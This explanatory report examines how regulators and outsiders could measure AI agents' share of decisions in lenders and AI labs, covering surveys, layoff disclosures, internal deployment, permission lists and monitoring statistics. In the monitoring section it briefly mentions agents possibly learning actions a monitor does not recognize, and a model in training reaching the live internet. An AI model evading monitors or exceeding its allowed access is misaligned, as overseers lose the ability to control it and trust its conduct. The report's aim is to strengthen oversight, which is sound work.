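If a lender reports only that AI decides 90% of its loans, readers can't tell whether people still control nearly all the money or almost none of it. A lender could truthfully report AI's share of the number of loans to impress investors, or AI's share of the money lent to reassure its regulator.

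Measuring the agent's share of decisions by value can understate harm. If the agent applies an unlawful pricing rule to all 80 small loans, it harms 80 borrowers even though little money is involved. Measuring by value also misses decisions that have no price. Deleting old loan records costs the lender almost nothing but could make every later investigation fail. A regulator would therefore need the agent's share by number and by value, along with a separate list of decisions that are hard to reverse.

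AI's share of decisions also depends on what counts as one decision. Suppose 300 people apply for a job, an AI system rejects 290, and a manager chooses one of the remaining ten. The manager made the only decision if each hire counts as one, but AI determined the outcome for 290 of the 300 applicants, or 97%. A company describing its hiring as human-led would prefer to count hires, while an applicant with a discrimination claim would care about the 97%.

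Pricing decisions are also hard to count. If a manager tells an agent to keep prices within 5% of a competitor's and the agent changes 10,000 prices overnight, one could say that the agent made 10,000 decisions or that the manager made the one that mattered. Anthropic monitored over a billion "agent decisions" in August 2026, apparently counting every action an agent proposed, though a company's board would not consider most of those actions decisions.

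### Evidence from ordinary firms

Ordinary firms handed decisions to software long before AI agents existed. Lenders approve applicants by statistical score, insurers price policies by formula, airlines change fares automatically, and employers filter applications by keyword. A lender that automates a high share of its decisions may therefore have done so for decades.

Unlike earlier automated systems, AI agents can use discretion. A credit score comes from a written formula, and an examiner can run it again on the same applicant. An agent might read an applicant's emails, decide that his explanation for a missed payment is unconvincing and ask for another document. If a lender replaced its scoring formula with such an agent, its share of automated decisions might not change, even though the decisions had become much harder to check. An examiner should ask separately how many decisions follow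 a fixed rule and how many an agent makes by its own judgment.

The large datasets on business use of AI do not make that distinction. In its January Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) studies traffic through its API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude, and says this traffic mostly reflects business use. In another analysis of millions of interactions, summarized in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls agents made through the API. Other industries were only beginning to use agents.

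A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as opening a file or sending a message. A coding agent might make hundreds of calls to fix one bug, while an agent could refuse a mortgage with just one. Software's share of tool calls may therefore be much larger than its share of consequential decisions, and agents could make many decisions in banking or insurance even if they make few tool calls there.

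In software, the use of AI agents is spreading well beyond the AI companies. In a study of about 400,000 interactive coding sessions, Anthropic reports that the share of projects showing signs of coding agents on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. These figures measure how much people use agents, and they could rise a great deal while people still made every decision about what to build.

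Anthropic's full Economic Index report estimates how much of each job Claude can perform, weighting tasks by importance and by how often Claude succeeds at them. By this measure, Claude can do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. Like benchmark scores, these estimates measure what AI could do, and employers may have handed over much less.

For lending, insurance, hiring and pricing, then, these data say little about who decides. An examiner would have to look at individual firms.

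### Asking who made the decision

As their seventh metric, Chan and colleagues propose that companies survey the people involved in high-stakes research decisions, such as which research to prioritize, which training runs to start and whether to deploy a model. A company would ask what part AI had played each time it made such a decision, and could also ask how much oversight people had exercised over that part. Chan and colleagues consider this one of the most feasible ways for companies to begin tracking how automation affects oversight. They suggest that governments collect the answers confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals.

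Someone still has to choose which decisions count as high-stakes and write the questions. At the lender, the list might include loans over a certain amount, changes to the pricing rule, and dismissals of compliance staff. The survey could ask who proposed the options, what the AI recommended, and whether the person who approved the decision could explain it without asking the AI. If she could not, an examiner would learn little by questioning her.

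Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, which would extend the idea to the whole economy. This requires a workable definition of "major". Many companies already have one in their written rules on which decisions only the board may make and how much money each manager may commit. A regulator could use those rules to choose which decisions to track, and could watch for companies that moved decisions off the board's list just before handing them to agents.

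"Mostly" is harder to define. A manager who accepts nearly every recommendation from an agent has formally made all the decisions, and no one can tell from the record of her approvals whether she thought about any of them. An average across the economy could also hide the firms that matter most. If one very large lender delegated everything and a thousand small ones delegated nothing, the average would still be close to zero.

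Staff surveys have a poor record on related questions. In a February risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticized the sample size and the granularity and framing of the questions, and noted that in its own earlier research it had found it difficult to get calibrated answers to similar surveys.

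The same problem recurred in METR's November review. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and a speedup for one person does not mean an equal speedup for the whole company.

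Chan and colleagues' survey might be more accurate, since people can probably recall who made a particular decision last week better than they can estimate how much faster they work. But they also have reasons to misreport who made it. An executive may not want to admit that an agent made her decision, because others might ask why the company needs her. If the decision was unlawful, she may prefer to say that the agent made it. Comparing her answers with the timing of messages and drafts would reveal some of the inaccurate ones.

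### Checking the figures from outside

Anthropic's index has a more basic weakness than any staff survey, because Claude both investigated Claude's part in the work and rated it. A separate Claude model as judge helps less than a second person would, since the two models may share the same faults. The judge could overstate AI's part by crediting it with work that people had quietly corrected, or understate it by overlooking agents' contributions that people had presented as their own. Changing the judge could also move the index even if the work stayed the same, so Anthropic would need to rate at least one month with both the old judge and the new one.

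An outside auditor with access to the underlying records could test Claude's ratings with fairly little work. She could draw 200 of the 15,000 tasks at random, read their records and rate each task without seeing Claude's answer. If she found that AI led 26% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. A sample of that size could reveal a true share of 10%, but it could not distinguish 26% from 23%. She would have to draw the sample herself, and she would learn nothing about tasks that never entered the records.

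Companies also choose which figures to publish and where. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had met its goal of an "automated research intern" by OpenAI's own metrics. OpenAI first published the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays as a disclosure about risk. It later repeated the figure as part of the case for its products, in a post about how customers spend more as they find more value in them. The post also said that people still set research priorities.

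Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its review, so the company had a commercial reason to care how its progress looked. It has said it will publish its metrics regularly, which would make it harder to drop an embarrassing one unnoticed. A fixed method and a publication date set in advance would help more.

Giving an outside evaluator access may not let the public check its findings. METR had data on unreleased models and could interview staff, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. According to Infobae, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions made METR's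 work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team had some internal disagreements, and that METR takes no payment for its work but receives access and free use of models from the companies.

A reviewer can reduce the problem by stating which conclusions rest on private evidence. METR tries to do this for Anthropic's February report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside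 organizations, with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could rerate a sample of the index and publish only the rate of agreement, which would reveal very little about how Anthropic trains its models.

An examiner at the lender could get a list of loans from the bank that handles its payments, instead of relying on the lender's own index, and ask for the record of who decided each one. She should check all ten large loans and sample the rest, because a random sample of 20 of the 100 loans would have about a one in ten chance of missing every large one. Refused applicants would not appear in the payment records, but lenders usually check applicants with a credit bureau, and the bureau's log of those checks would give her a list of applicants that the lender could not edit.

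## What can headcount and spending show?

An examiner may be able to demand records from a lender's bank, but journalists, small creditors and the public usually cannot. They depend on what companies publish or file with the government, such as headcounts in annual reports, layoff notices, job advertisements and accounts. Most of these are rough exposure measures, because companies compile them for purposes that have little to do with AI agents.

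### Headcount and revenue per employee

The software company Oracle disclosed in June 2026 that its workforce had fallen 13% over its fiscal year, from 162,000 to 141,000. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) presents this as a sign that public companies are starting to connect job losses with AI. But a drop of that size could mean that AI took over the work of 21,000 people, that Oracle gave up some of its business, or that it moved the work to contractors.

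Revenue per employee helps rule out a loss of business, since a company that loses customers usually loses revenue. Suppose the lender earns $20 million a year with 50 employees, or $400,000 each. If it replaces its 40 officers with agents and earns the same amount, revenue per employee rises to $2 million. It would rise just as much if the 40 officers went to work for a contractor, and a rise in interest rates could increase it with no change in staff. Comparing a firm with its own past is safer than comparing it with other firms, because a company that earns its money from patent royalties may always have had very few employees.

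For AI companies, Chan and colleagues propose a more detailed headcount as their eleventh metric. It records the number and seniority of AI researchers on each team and how widely their performance varies. A company could estimate performance from salaries, code contributions or the computing budgets it gives researchers. If a few researchers with AI tools can do most of the work, the company may employ fewer researchers, leaving fewer people to check results. A widening gap in performance could show that the tools have become powerful enough to give their best users an advantage over other researchers. Outsiders can estimate headcount and hiring from sites such as LinkedIn, but not performance.

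Headcount can also stay level or rise until automation is almost complete. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable as long as AI systems still depend on people for some step. For example, if agents prepared the lender's files in minutes, the lender could accept far more applications and might hire ten more officers to decide them. Once agents could decide loans as well, the lender might cut all fifty officers within a few months.

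Job advertisements may change before headcount does, because a firm that expects to replace its loan officers can stop recruiting long before it dismisses anyone. But some advertisements are for jobs that do not exist or that the employer has no immediate plan to fill. National Law Review's *Governor Hochul Re-Elected* (2026) describes a bill, passed by New York's legislature in June, requiring employers with 100 or more staff to say in each advertisement whether they intend to fill the job within 90 days. Without such a rule, a firm could keep advertising for loan officers after it had stopped hiring them.

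### Spending on computing and on staff

If AI systems take over research, a company's spending should shift from salaries to computing. Chan and colleagues' thirteenth metric, the capital share, tracks this for research and development (R&D):

capital share = (computing costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending) × 100

The total includes staff, computing and all other costs. Companies already track these amounts for budgets and taxes, so the calculation is easy. The table shows the calculation for an invented AI company, in millions of dollars.

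| | Staff | Computing | Other | Total | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 400 | 500 | 100 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Larger training run, same staff | 400 | 1,500 | 100 | 2,000 | 75% |
| Agents replace half the staff | 200 | 600 | 100 | 900 | 67% |
| Agents replace half the staff, and computing prices halve | 200 | 300 | 100 | 600 | 50% |

The capital share rises most when the company trains a larger model and replaces nobody, and it doesn't change when agents replace half the staff just as computing gets cheaper. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that training runs, computing prices and waste can all distort the metric, and they suggest combining it with a breakdown of what the computing is used for. An outsider who can't get that breakdown should at least look at staff spending in dollars, which halves in both cases where agents replace staff and stays at $400 million when the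 company only trains a larger model.

At an ordinary firm, computing's share of combined spending on staff and computing may look low because agents can cost much less than the people they replace. Suppose a lender spends $4 million a year on forty loan officers, $1.5 million on ten other employees and $100,000 on computing. It then replaces the officers with agents that cost $400,000 a year. Computing's share rises from 2% to only 25%, although agents now decide every loan.

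The lender's accounts could also overstate automation. If it buys AI software from a supplier whose employees quietly assess the difficult applications, their wages appear in the lender's accounts as spending on software. Chan and colleagues mention a broader measure that would address this, but an outsider could not calculate it from one firm's accounts. This measure, the network-adjusted capital share, estimates how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain.

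### What employers report about layoffs

In the United States, the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws require employers above a certain size to give notice before large layoffs. Since March 2025, New York's form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it then name the technology, according to an article in National Law Review. In the first year, more than 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, filed notices and none blamed automation, a state spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg Law (*AI-Related Layoffs Test New York's Ability to Track Job Losses*, 2026).

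If automation had contributed to layoffs at 5% of companies and all had answered truthfully, the chance that none of the 160 would have reported it is about 1 in 3,700. If the share were 2%, the chance would still be only 4%. So either automation played a part in very few of these layoffs, or companies did not report it.

Employers cited AI as the reason for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 at the same point in 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts. The 2026 figure was 21% of all cuts (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Consumer goods makers and insurers were among the companies citing AI in November, so the explanation has spread beyond technology firms.

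The two counts suggest that an employer's explanation depends on who hears it, but they cover different places and mostly different months, so they don't prove that anyone lied to New York. A chief executive who hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient, but has little to gain by telling a state agency the same thing. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

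The share of layoffs blamed on AI also depends on whether one counts layoff events or jobs. SkillSyncer, which tracks layoffs, found that employers cited AI or automation as a contributing cause in 56% of the 267 layoff events it had recorded in 2026 by July 1. That is compatible with Challenger's 21%, which is a share of jobs. If a company cuts 1,000 jobs and mentions AI as one reason among several, the event counts toward the 56% even if AI replaced only ten people.

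Layoff counts leave out the people companies never hire. To include them, an economist can compare employment in jobs that AI could largely do with employment in jobs that it couldn't, preferably within the same firm so that a bad year affects both groups. Suppose an insurer goes from 200 claims handlers to 160, a drop of 20%, and from 100 building inspectors to 95, a drop of 5%. The difference of 15 percentage points is an estimate of AI's effect, but it would be wrong if the insurer had moved claims handling abroad.

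Even a correct estimate could miss a large transfer of decisions to AI agents. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) cites experts who think AI's biggest effect may be to change the tasks people do at work rather than to cause mass unemployment. If so, the insurer might keep all 200 claims handlers and have them answer customers' calls while agents decide the claims. Employment would not change, but a regulator investigating a refused claim would find that none of the 200 handlers had decided it.

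### Laws on reporting AI-related job cuts

No federal law requires companies to report job cuts caused by AI, though a bill by Senators Warner and Hawley, now before Congress, would do so. Warner and Senator Budd have also proposed a voluntary database, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support. According to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*, their bill would bar agencies from drawing an "adverse inference" when a company declines to take part. This may persuade more companies to join, but a company with something to hide could stay out, and officials could not treat its absence as a warning.

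Some states have gone further. Connecticut's new AI law, which took effect in October 2026, requires employers to address in their layoff notices whether the cuts are related to AI or other technological change, according to Giella. California's Senate Bill 951, which Governor Newsom signed in September, covers layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automation. Employers must put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice and list the jobs lost, the functions to be automated and the type of technology. National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* gives the California law's effective date as January 1, 2027, but Giella gives July 2027.

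California's notices will be much more informative than New York's checkbox if employers file them honestly. But as National Law Review's *New California Laws Regulate Employers’ Use of AI in the Workplace* points out, the law doesn't define "in substantial part", so an employer with several reasons for a layoff can decide that automation was a minor one.

Many small firms don't have to file these notices. The federal act generally applies to employers with at least 100 full-time staff, and California's law applies to sites with at least 75 people, so the lender, with 50 employees, could dismiss all 40 officers without filing under either. New York's law applies to employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state, so the lender would have to file if all its employees worked full time there. A larger lender could avoid filing by not replacing officers who leave.

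A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2026, the AI Labor Information Act, would cover some of these cases. Companies with more than 50 employees, and publicly traded companies of any size, would have to estimate each year how many people AI had displaced and how many positions they had left unfilled because of it. They would also have to describe the tasks AI performs and any human oversight of it, so the state would get some information about control as well as exposure. However, the reports would be due by March 1 each year, so the state might not learn of a January displacement until 14 months later. In late August, the bill's sponsor was still calling on Governor Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

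A company's headcount also misses jobs lost at its contractors. The Teamsters (2026), a union campaigning to make Amazon employ its delivery drivers directly, alleges that Amazon has closed 35 delivery contractors in New York since 2018, eliminating more than 3,500 jobs. The union says that most such contractors have Amazon as their only customer and that most of the drivers never received the notice the law requires. The dispute is not about AI, but a company could use the same arrangement to automate work without changing its own headcount. The Fair Warning Act, a federal bill described in Mondaq's *Congress Proposes Major Overhaul Of WARN*, would also require companies that control a contractor's layoffs to give notice.

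### Counting the people who can object

Better reports of job losses would not show whether outsiders had lost control, because employees act as a check on their employer mainly in the things they take part in or can see. A firm of five people can run hundreds of agents and be well supervised if two of the five check samples of the agents' work and an outside accountant can see every payment. Even a firm of 5,000 may have nobody who reviews what its agents do.

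Total headcount can mislead because it doesn't show which jobs were cut. Suppose two lenders each employ 50 people, including four whose job is to check the others: a compliance manager, an internal auditor, a lawyer and a complaints investigator. Both hand all loan decisions to AI agents. The first dismisses its 40 loan officers and keeps the four checkers, so its headcount falls by 80%. The second retrains its loan officers to sell loans and dismisses the four checkers. Its headcount falls by only 8%, but it no longer has anyone whose job is to find out why an agent refused a loan.

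The number of people in these control roles may therefore be a better indicator than total headcount, especially once agents do most of the ordinary work. Each role provides a different check. A compliance manager knows what the law requires and usually deals with the regulator. An internal auditor can ask for records that other managers would rather not show. At an AI company, safety staff test whether the agents behave as intended. Lawyers can refuse to approve a plan, but their duty of confidentiality limits what they can tell outsiders. The engineer who maintains the agents' logs may matter as much as any of them, because she would know if someone had deleted the records.

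Job titles are therefore a poor guide to whom to count. A better count would include anyone who can see what the agents did and can either stop it or report it, and would note separately how many of these people the chief executive can dismiss at will. Chan and colleagues' headcount metric would include only some of them. It separates safety teams from those that train models but excludes legal and business staff, so an AI company could dismiss its entire legal department without changing the figure.

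A company with few auditors could answer that better tools let one auditor do the work of four. That may be true, and a large compliance department can also be powerless. Headcount is more informative alongside the volume of decisions and some evidence that the staff still find problems. Companies could also inflate their compliance headcount by giving salespeople compliance titles, which outsiders would struggle to detect on LinkedIn.

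Departures are harder to disguise. If each employee has a one in ten chance of leaving in an ordinary year, independently of the others, the chance that at least three of a lender's four checkers leave in the same year is about 1 in 270. About four in 1,000 such lenders would lose that many by coincidence, and probably more in practice, since colleagues often follow one another to a new job. Three departures would therefore not prove anything, but a regulator that noticed them could call the people who left and ask why.

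## How much AI runs inside an organization before outsiders see it?

Internal deployment is an organization's use of an AI system for its own work, whether or not the public can use that system. Examples include a lender running AI agents in its own business and an AI company using an unreleased model to write its own software. A compliance manager who has left the lender could tell a regulator how many agents it was running and what they could do, but outsiders have few other ways to find out.

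Many rules for AI companies apply only once a company releases a model. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that these rules miss the risks of automated research, because companies use frontier models internally before the public gets them. They cite Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as examples, and note that some recent incidents involved models the public could not use. California's SB 53 does require developers to assess and report catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026).

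Once a company releases a model, customers can report its faults and independent researchers can run their own tests. Before then, only the developer and those it chooses can test the model. A company may have good reasons to wait, such as unfinished safety tests, so a long delay does not show bad intent. But if its agents already run on the model, the company is relying on a system it is still checking for faults.

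Measures of exposure from internal deployment include the time between a model's first use inside the company and its public release, the number of agents running at once, the systems they can reach and the computing power they use. The share of the agents' activity that the company monitors is a measure of control.

### The gap between internal use and release

The length of the gap between internal use and outside access depends on which dates a company picks. Suppose it opens a new model to 20 researchers on March 1, all staff on April 1, selected customers on May 1, and everyone else on June 15.

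| Gap measured from | To access for selected customers | To public release |
|---|---|---|
| First use by 20 researchers | 61 days | 106 days |
| Use by all staff | 30 days | 75 days |

The company could truthfully report a gap of either 30 or 106 days. The longer figure is more useful to outsiders because 20 researchers can already run a great many agents, and most independent testers have to wait for the public release.

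Evidence from real models shows that there is a gap between first internal use and release, but not how long it lasts. Bodkin and colleagues do not date the first internal use of Mythos or Astra, so readers cannot calculate the gap from their examples. According to ETV Bharat, METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models, but the full gap cannot be measured until a model is released. A company could use its access logs to find when its staff first used a model, and publish that date without revealing anything about how the model works.

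Outside reviews can also fall behind new models. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and explicitly excludes the newer Mythos Preview.

When AI progress speeds up, outsiders can fall further behind even if the delay before they see a model stays the same. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, cites an estimate from METR's November report that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a two-month delay covers as much progress as four months did before. Released models alone may not reveal the acceleration. thezvi argues that they could be read as showing a steady pace with one jump, at Mythos, but that the scores of internal models rule out that reading.

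A company could instead publish how far ahead its internal models are. OpenAI has started to do this with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token of unseen text, with lower scores being better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the logarithm of this score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8 for the company's models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the published chart shows a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model.

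Perplexity reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but have about the same perplexity. OpenAI made most of its progress between them in later stages of training, so an internal model could be far more capable than the released one and have nearly the same perplexity. Perplexity is also difficult to compare across companies, because they use different test data and divide text into tokens differently.

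### How many agents, and what they can reach

In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on research and engineering, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes figures that other AI companies could publish too. The count covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and one month's count isn't enough to tell how fast the number is growing.

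The number of agents running at once is a poor measure of how much work they do. If the lender starts 500 agents together and each runs for one minute, their total running time is the same as that of one agent working for eight hours and 20 minutes. An examiner would count 500 agents during that minute but might find none five minutes later. Total running time would be a fairer measure of activity, and the highest number running at once would show how quickly the agents could spread a mistake.

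The agents' access matters more than either. An agent that can delete the lender's loan records is more dangerous than a thousand that can only read public websites. Help Net Security describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, which found that coding agents at AI companies have access to live infrastructure and research pipelines, and potentially to the systems that train and test future models. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that for agents in general, tools that let them act by editing files, running code or making payments rose from 27% of the tools used in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

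Chan and colleagues propose permission lists as their fourteenth metric. These lists record which actions AI systems may take at each level of human approval, including no approval. A company could add how many agents hold each permission. Suppose a lender has 60 agents, two of which can release payments. A year later it has 55 agents, and ten can release payments, a fivefold increase despite the smaller total.

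A written list may also be out of date. According to the Oxford and SaferAI analysis, exceptions to permissions pile up through everyday decisions that each seem sensible. An examiner should compare the list with the access the lender's computer systems actually grant.

### What the monitoring figures show

Anthropic says an automated monitor checks every action by these agents before they carry it out, usually within seconds. Mint reports that the monitor analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. That is at least 21,000 blocks, or nearly 700 a day. People could not have checked that many decisions themselves. At ten seconds each, a billion decisions would take 2.8 million hours, a month's work for about 17,000 people.

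The block rate does not show how many harmful actions the monitor missed. Assuming every block was correct, the monitor let through about 2,300 harmful actions in August if it caught 90% of them, and 21,000 if it caught half. The published rate would be one in 47,000 in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor stopped.

A falling block rate would be ambiguous too. The agents might be behaving better, or they might have learned to do things the monitor does not recognize. The rate would also halve if agents began splitting each task into twice as many steps and the number of blocks stayed the same. Anthropic could help readers distinguish these cases by publishing blocks per task and blocks by type of action.

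A second system later reviews transcripts, which are records of what the agents did. Each week it flags about 100,000 of them for more automated review and sends about 50 of the highest-priority cases to people. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the system flags one or two transcripts per thousand. It must therefore process 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see roughly one in every one to two million.

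These figures are hard to reconcile with the billion decisions in August, which average about 226 million a week. That would be only two to five per transcript. Either most transcripts are very short or the second system covers many agents that the first figure leaves out. Outsiders can't safely combine the two figures until Anthropic explains what each one covers.

The figure of 50 cases a week may reflect how many the staff have time to read. If Anthropic sends its reviewers the 50 worst cases every week, the figure will stay at 50 even if serious cases double. In June, Help Net Security reported that people at Anthropic read about 30 summaries a week. The difference could be due to more serious cases or more reviewers, and the two figures may not count the same thing.

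Reviewers could estimate how many serious cases they are missing by reading a random sample of the flagged transcripts that never reached them. If they read 300 and found nothing serious, the true share of serious cases could still be as high as 1%, with 95% confidence. One percent of 100,000 transcripts is 1,000 serious cases a week, 20 times as many as people now see. To bring that limit down to 50 a week, reviewers would have to read about 6,000 transcripts without finding a serious case.

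A company's figure for the share of AI activity it monitors is only as reliable as its list of what it should monitor. OpenAI says it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. But Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found that about 10% of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the problems. The article adds that Anthropic publishes no percentage for its high-risk internal use. An auditor could check such a figure by comparing the monitor's records with an independent record of traffic, such as the computing bill.

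The delay before review also matters. OpenAI's review of coding traffic arrives about 30 minutes later, and a colleague may already have merged the code by then. If 30,000 agents running around the clock made all of Anthropic's billion decisions, each agent made about 45 an hour. At that rate, an agent would make about 22 more decisions before a review with a 30-minute delay arrived.

Reviews can be quicker. When a model in training reached the live internet in September, OpenAI's system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. One fast response does not show the typical delay. Companies should publish their slowest response times along with the average, since an agent can do the most damage when the response is slowest.

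Monitoring may be weakest just after a company starts using a new model. According to the Oxford and SaferAI analysis, the new model behaves differently from its first day, but the monitor's rules are still based on the previous model's behaviour until someone updates them. The company could still report that it monitors 100% of activity, so it would be useful to also report how many days each new model runs before it has a monitor suited to it.

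### Computing power for safety and for other work

Anthropic also disclosed that in the week of July 13 to 20, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research and development driven by AI, the share was about 12%.

If AI-driven work is part of the total, the two figures imply that it used at most about half of the computing, or a little more if the shares were rounded. Suppose the total was 100 units, of which 6 went to safety. If AI-driven work had used 60 units, 12% of that would be 7.2 units for safety, more than the 6 units for all safety work.

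Both figures probably understate safety work. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* explains that Anthropic counted computing that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. Business Today adds that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing. For example, ten people might find a serious flaw by reading transcripts and use almost no computing.

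One week is a short sample. If Anthropic started a training run the following week that doubled its research computing from 100 units to 200, the share used for safety would fall from 6% to 3% with no cut in safety work. Reporting the amount as well as the share would show readers that safety work had not been cut, although a company may not want competitors to know the amount.

The split also does not show how much computing Anthropic uses to run agents for its own work. Chan and colleagues would measure this with their twelfth metric, the distribution of computing across research activities. They expect automation to shift computing towards internal inference, which means running finished models for the company's own work. A company would first need a way to classify its computing, because an agent that runs an experiment to improve the next model could count as inference, research or part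 of training.

### Agents inside ordinary firms

The lender will never release its agents to the public, so its equivalent gap runs from the agents' first real loan decision until the regulator learns that agents are deciding loans. Without a product launch to alert outsiders, the gap could last for years.

Counts like Anthropic's are hard to find for ordinary firms. In an Anthropic survey, 57% of organizations said they used agents for multi-stage work, including 16% that used them for processes spanning several teams. This suggests that agents are common, but Anthropic sells agents, and a firm with one agent counts the same in the survey as a firm with 10,000.

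American bank supervisors cannot assume that a bank keeps a register of its AI agents. Banks seem the most likely organizations to keep one, because supervisors have long expected them to document the statistical models they use. But in 2026, American supervisors revised their guidance on these models and wrote that generative and agentic AI "are not within the scope of this guidance", as Bodkin and colleagues point out. A bank could follow the guidance fully by documenting its credit-scoring formula and logging the formula's problems, yet keep no such record for an agent that decides the same loans. It may still keep one for its own purposes.

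A useful register for the lender would list each agent's model, the systems it can reach, its spending limit, the date it was first used and the manager responsible for it. The examiner could check it against records the lender does not control. If the register lists 60 agents but the AI supplier has issued 85 access keys, she can ask what the other 25 keys are for. Some agents may use more than one key, so the mismatch would not prove that the lender was hiding agents.

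Srikumar and Nguyen argue that firms in banking and health care are putting agents into critical work without the means to monitor them. They give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. They say that recording every step would cost too much and that the data are spread among companies that don't share them. Automated real-time checks add to the cost, and one set that Anthropic tested on its models' output could raise the cost of running a model by over 20%.

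For the lender in the last section, whose agents cost $400,000 a year, a 20% increase would add $80,000, a small amount compared with the $3.6 million a year it saved by replacing its officers. A firm like this could probably afford to monitor in real time, though its managers may choose not to because of the cost. The scattered data are a more serious obstacle, since the lender cannot record what happens inside a supplier's system unless the supplier agrees.

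### Estimating from outside

Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a company has without its cooperation. Chan and colleagues consider the distribution of computing power one of the most feasible metrics for third parties to estimate from public sources. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so companies are unlikely to leave many of them idle for long. A company that spends $1 billion on chips at $25,000 to $40,000 each gets between 25,000 and 40,000 chips. Outsiders can also estimate computing power from electricity use, because chips need a fairly predictable amount of power.

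Estimating the number of agents from the number of chips adds much more error. The table shows how the error grows for a hypothetical data centre that draws 100 megawatts. Each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, uses between 1.2 and 2 kilowatts.

| Quantity | Low estimate | High estimate | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the data centre | 50,000 | 83,000 | 1.7 |
| Share of chips running internal agents | 5% | 30% | 6 |
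| Agents per chip | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Internal agents at once | 2,500 | 250,000 | 100 |

The highest estimate is 100 times the lowest. These extremes are unlikely because all three inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, a range with the same confidence level as the input ranges would run from about 5,700 to 110,000 agents. The top of that range is still 19 times the bottom, and better data on electricity would barely narrow it, since most of the error comes from the other two inputs.

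Another approach is to estimate a company's total computing and subtract what it uses for customers and for training. Suppose the total is 100 units, customers use 60 and training uses 30, each with an error of 10 units either way. Internal use is then 10 units. If the errors are independent, that result has an error of about 17 units, so it is consistent with anything from zero to 27 units. Outsiders would face the same problem with spending on inference, because a company's accounts may combine what it spends on customers with what it spends on its own agents.

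Repeating the same estimate every few months could still reveal a large change, since many of the errors would stay the same. But the estimates would miss a doubling in the number of agents if the company found a way to run twice as many on each chip, because its electricity bill would not change.

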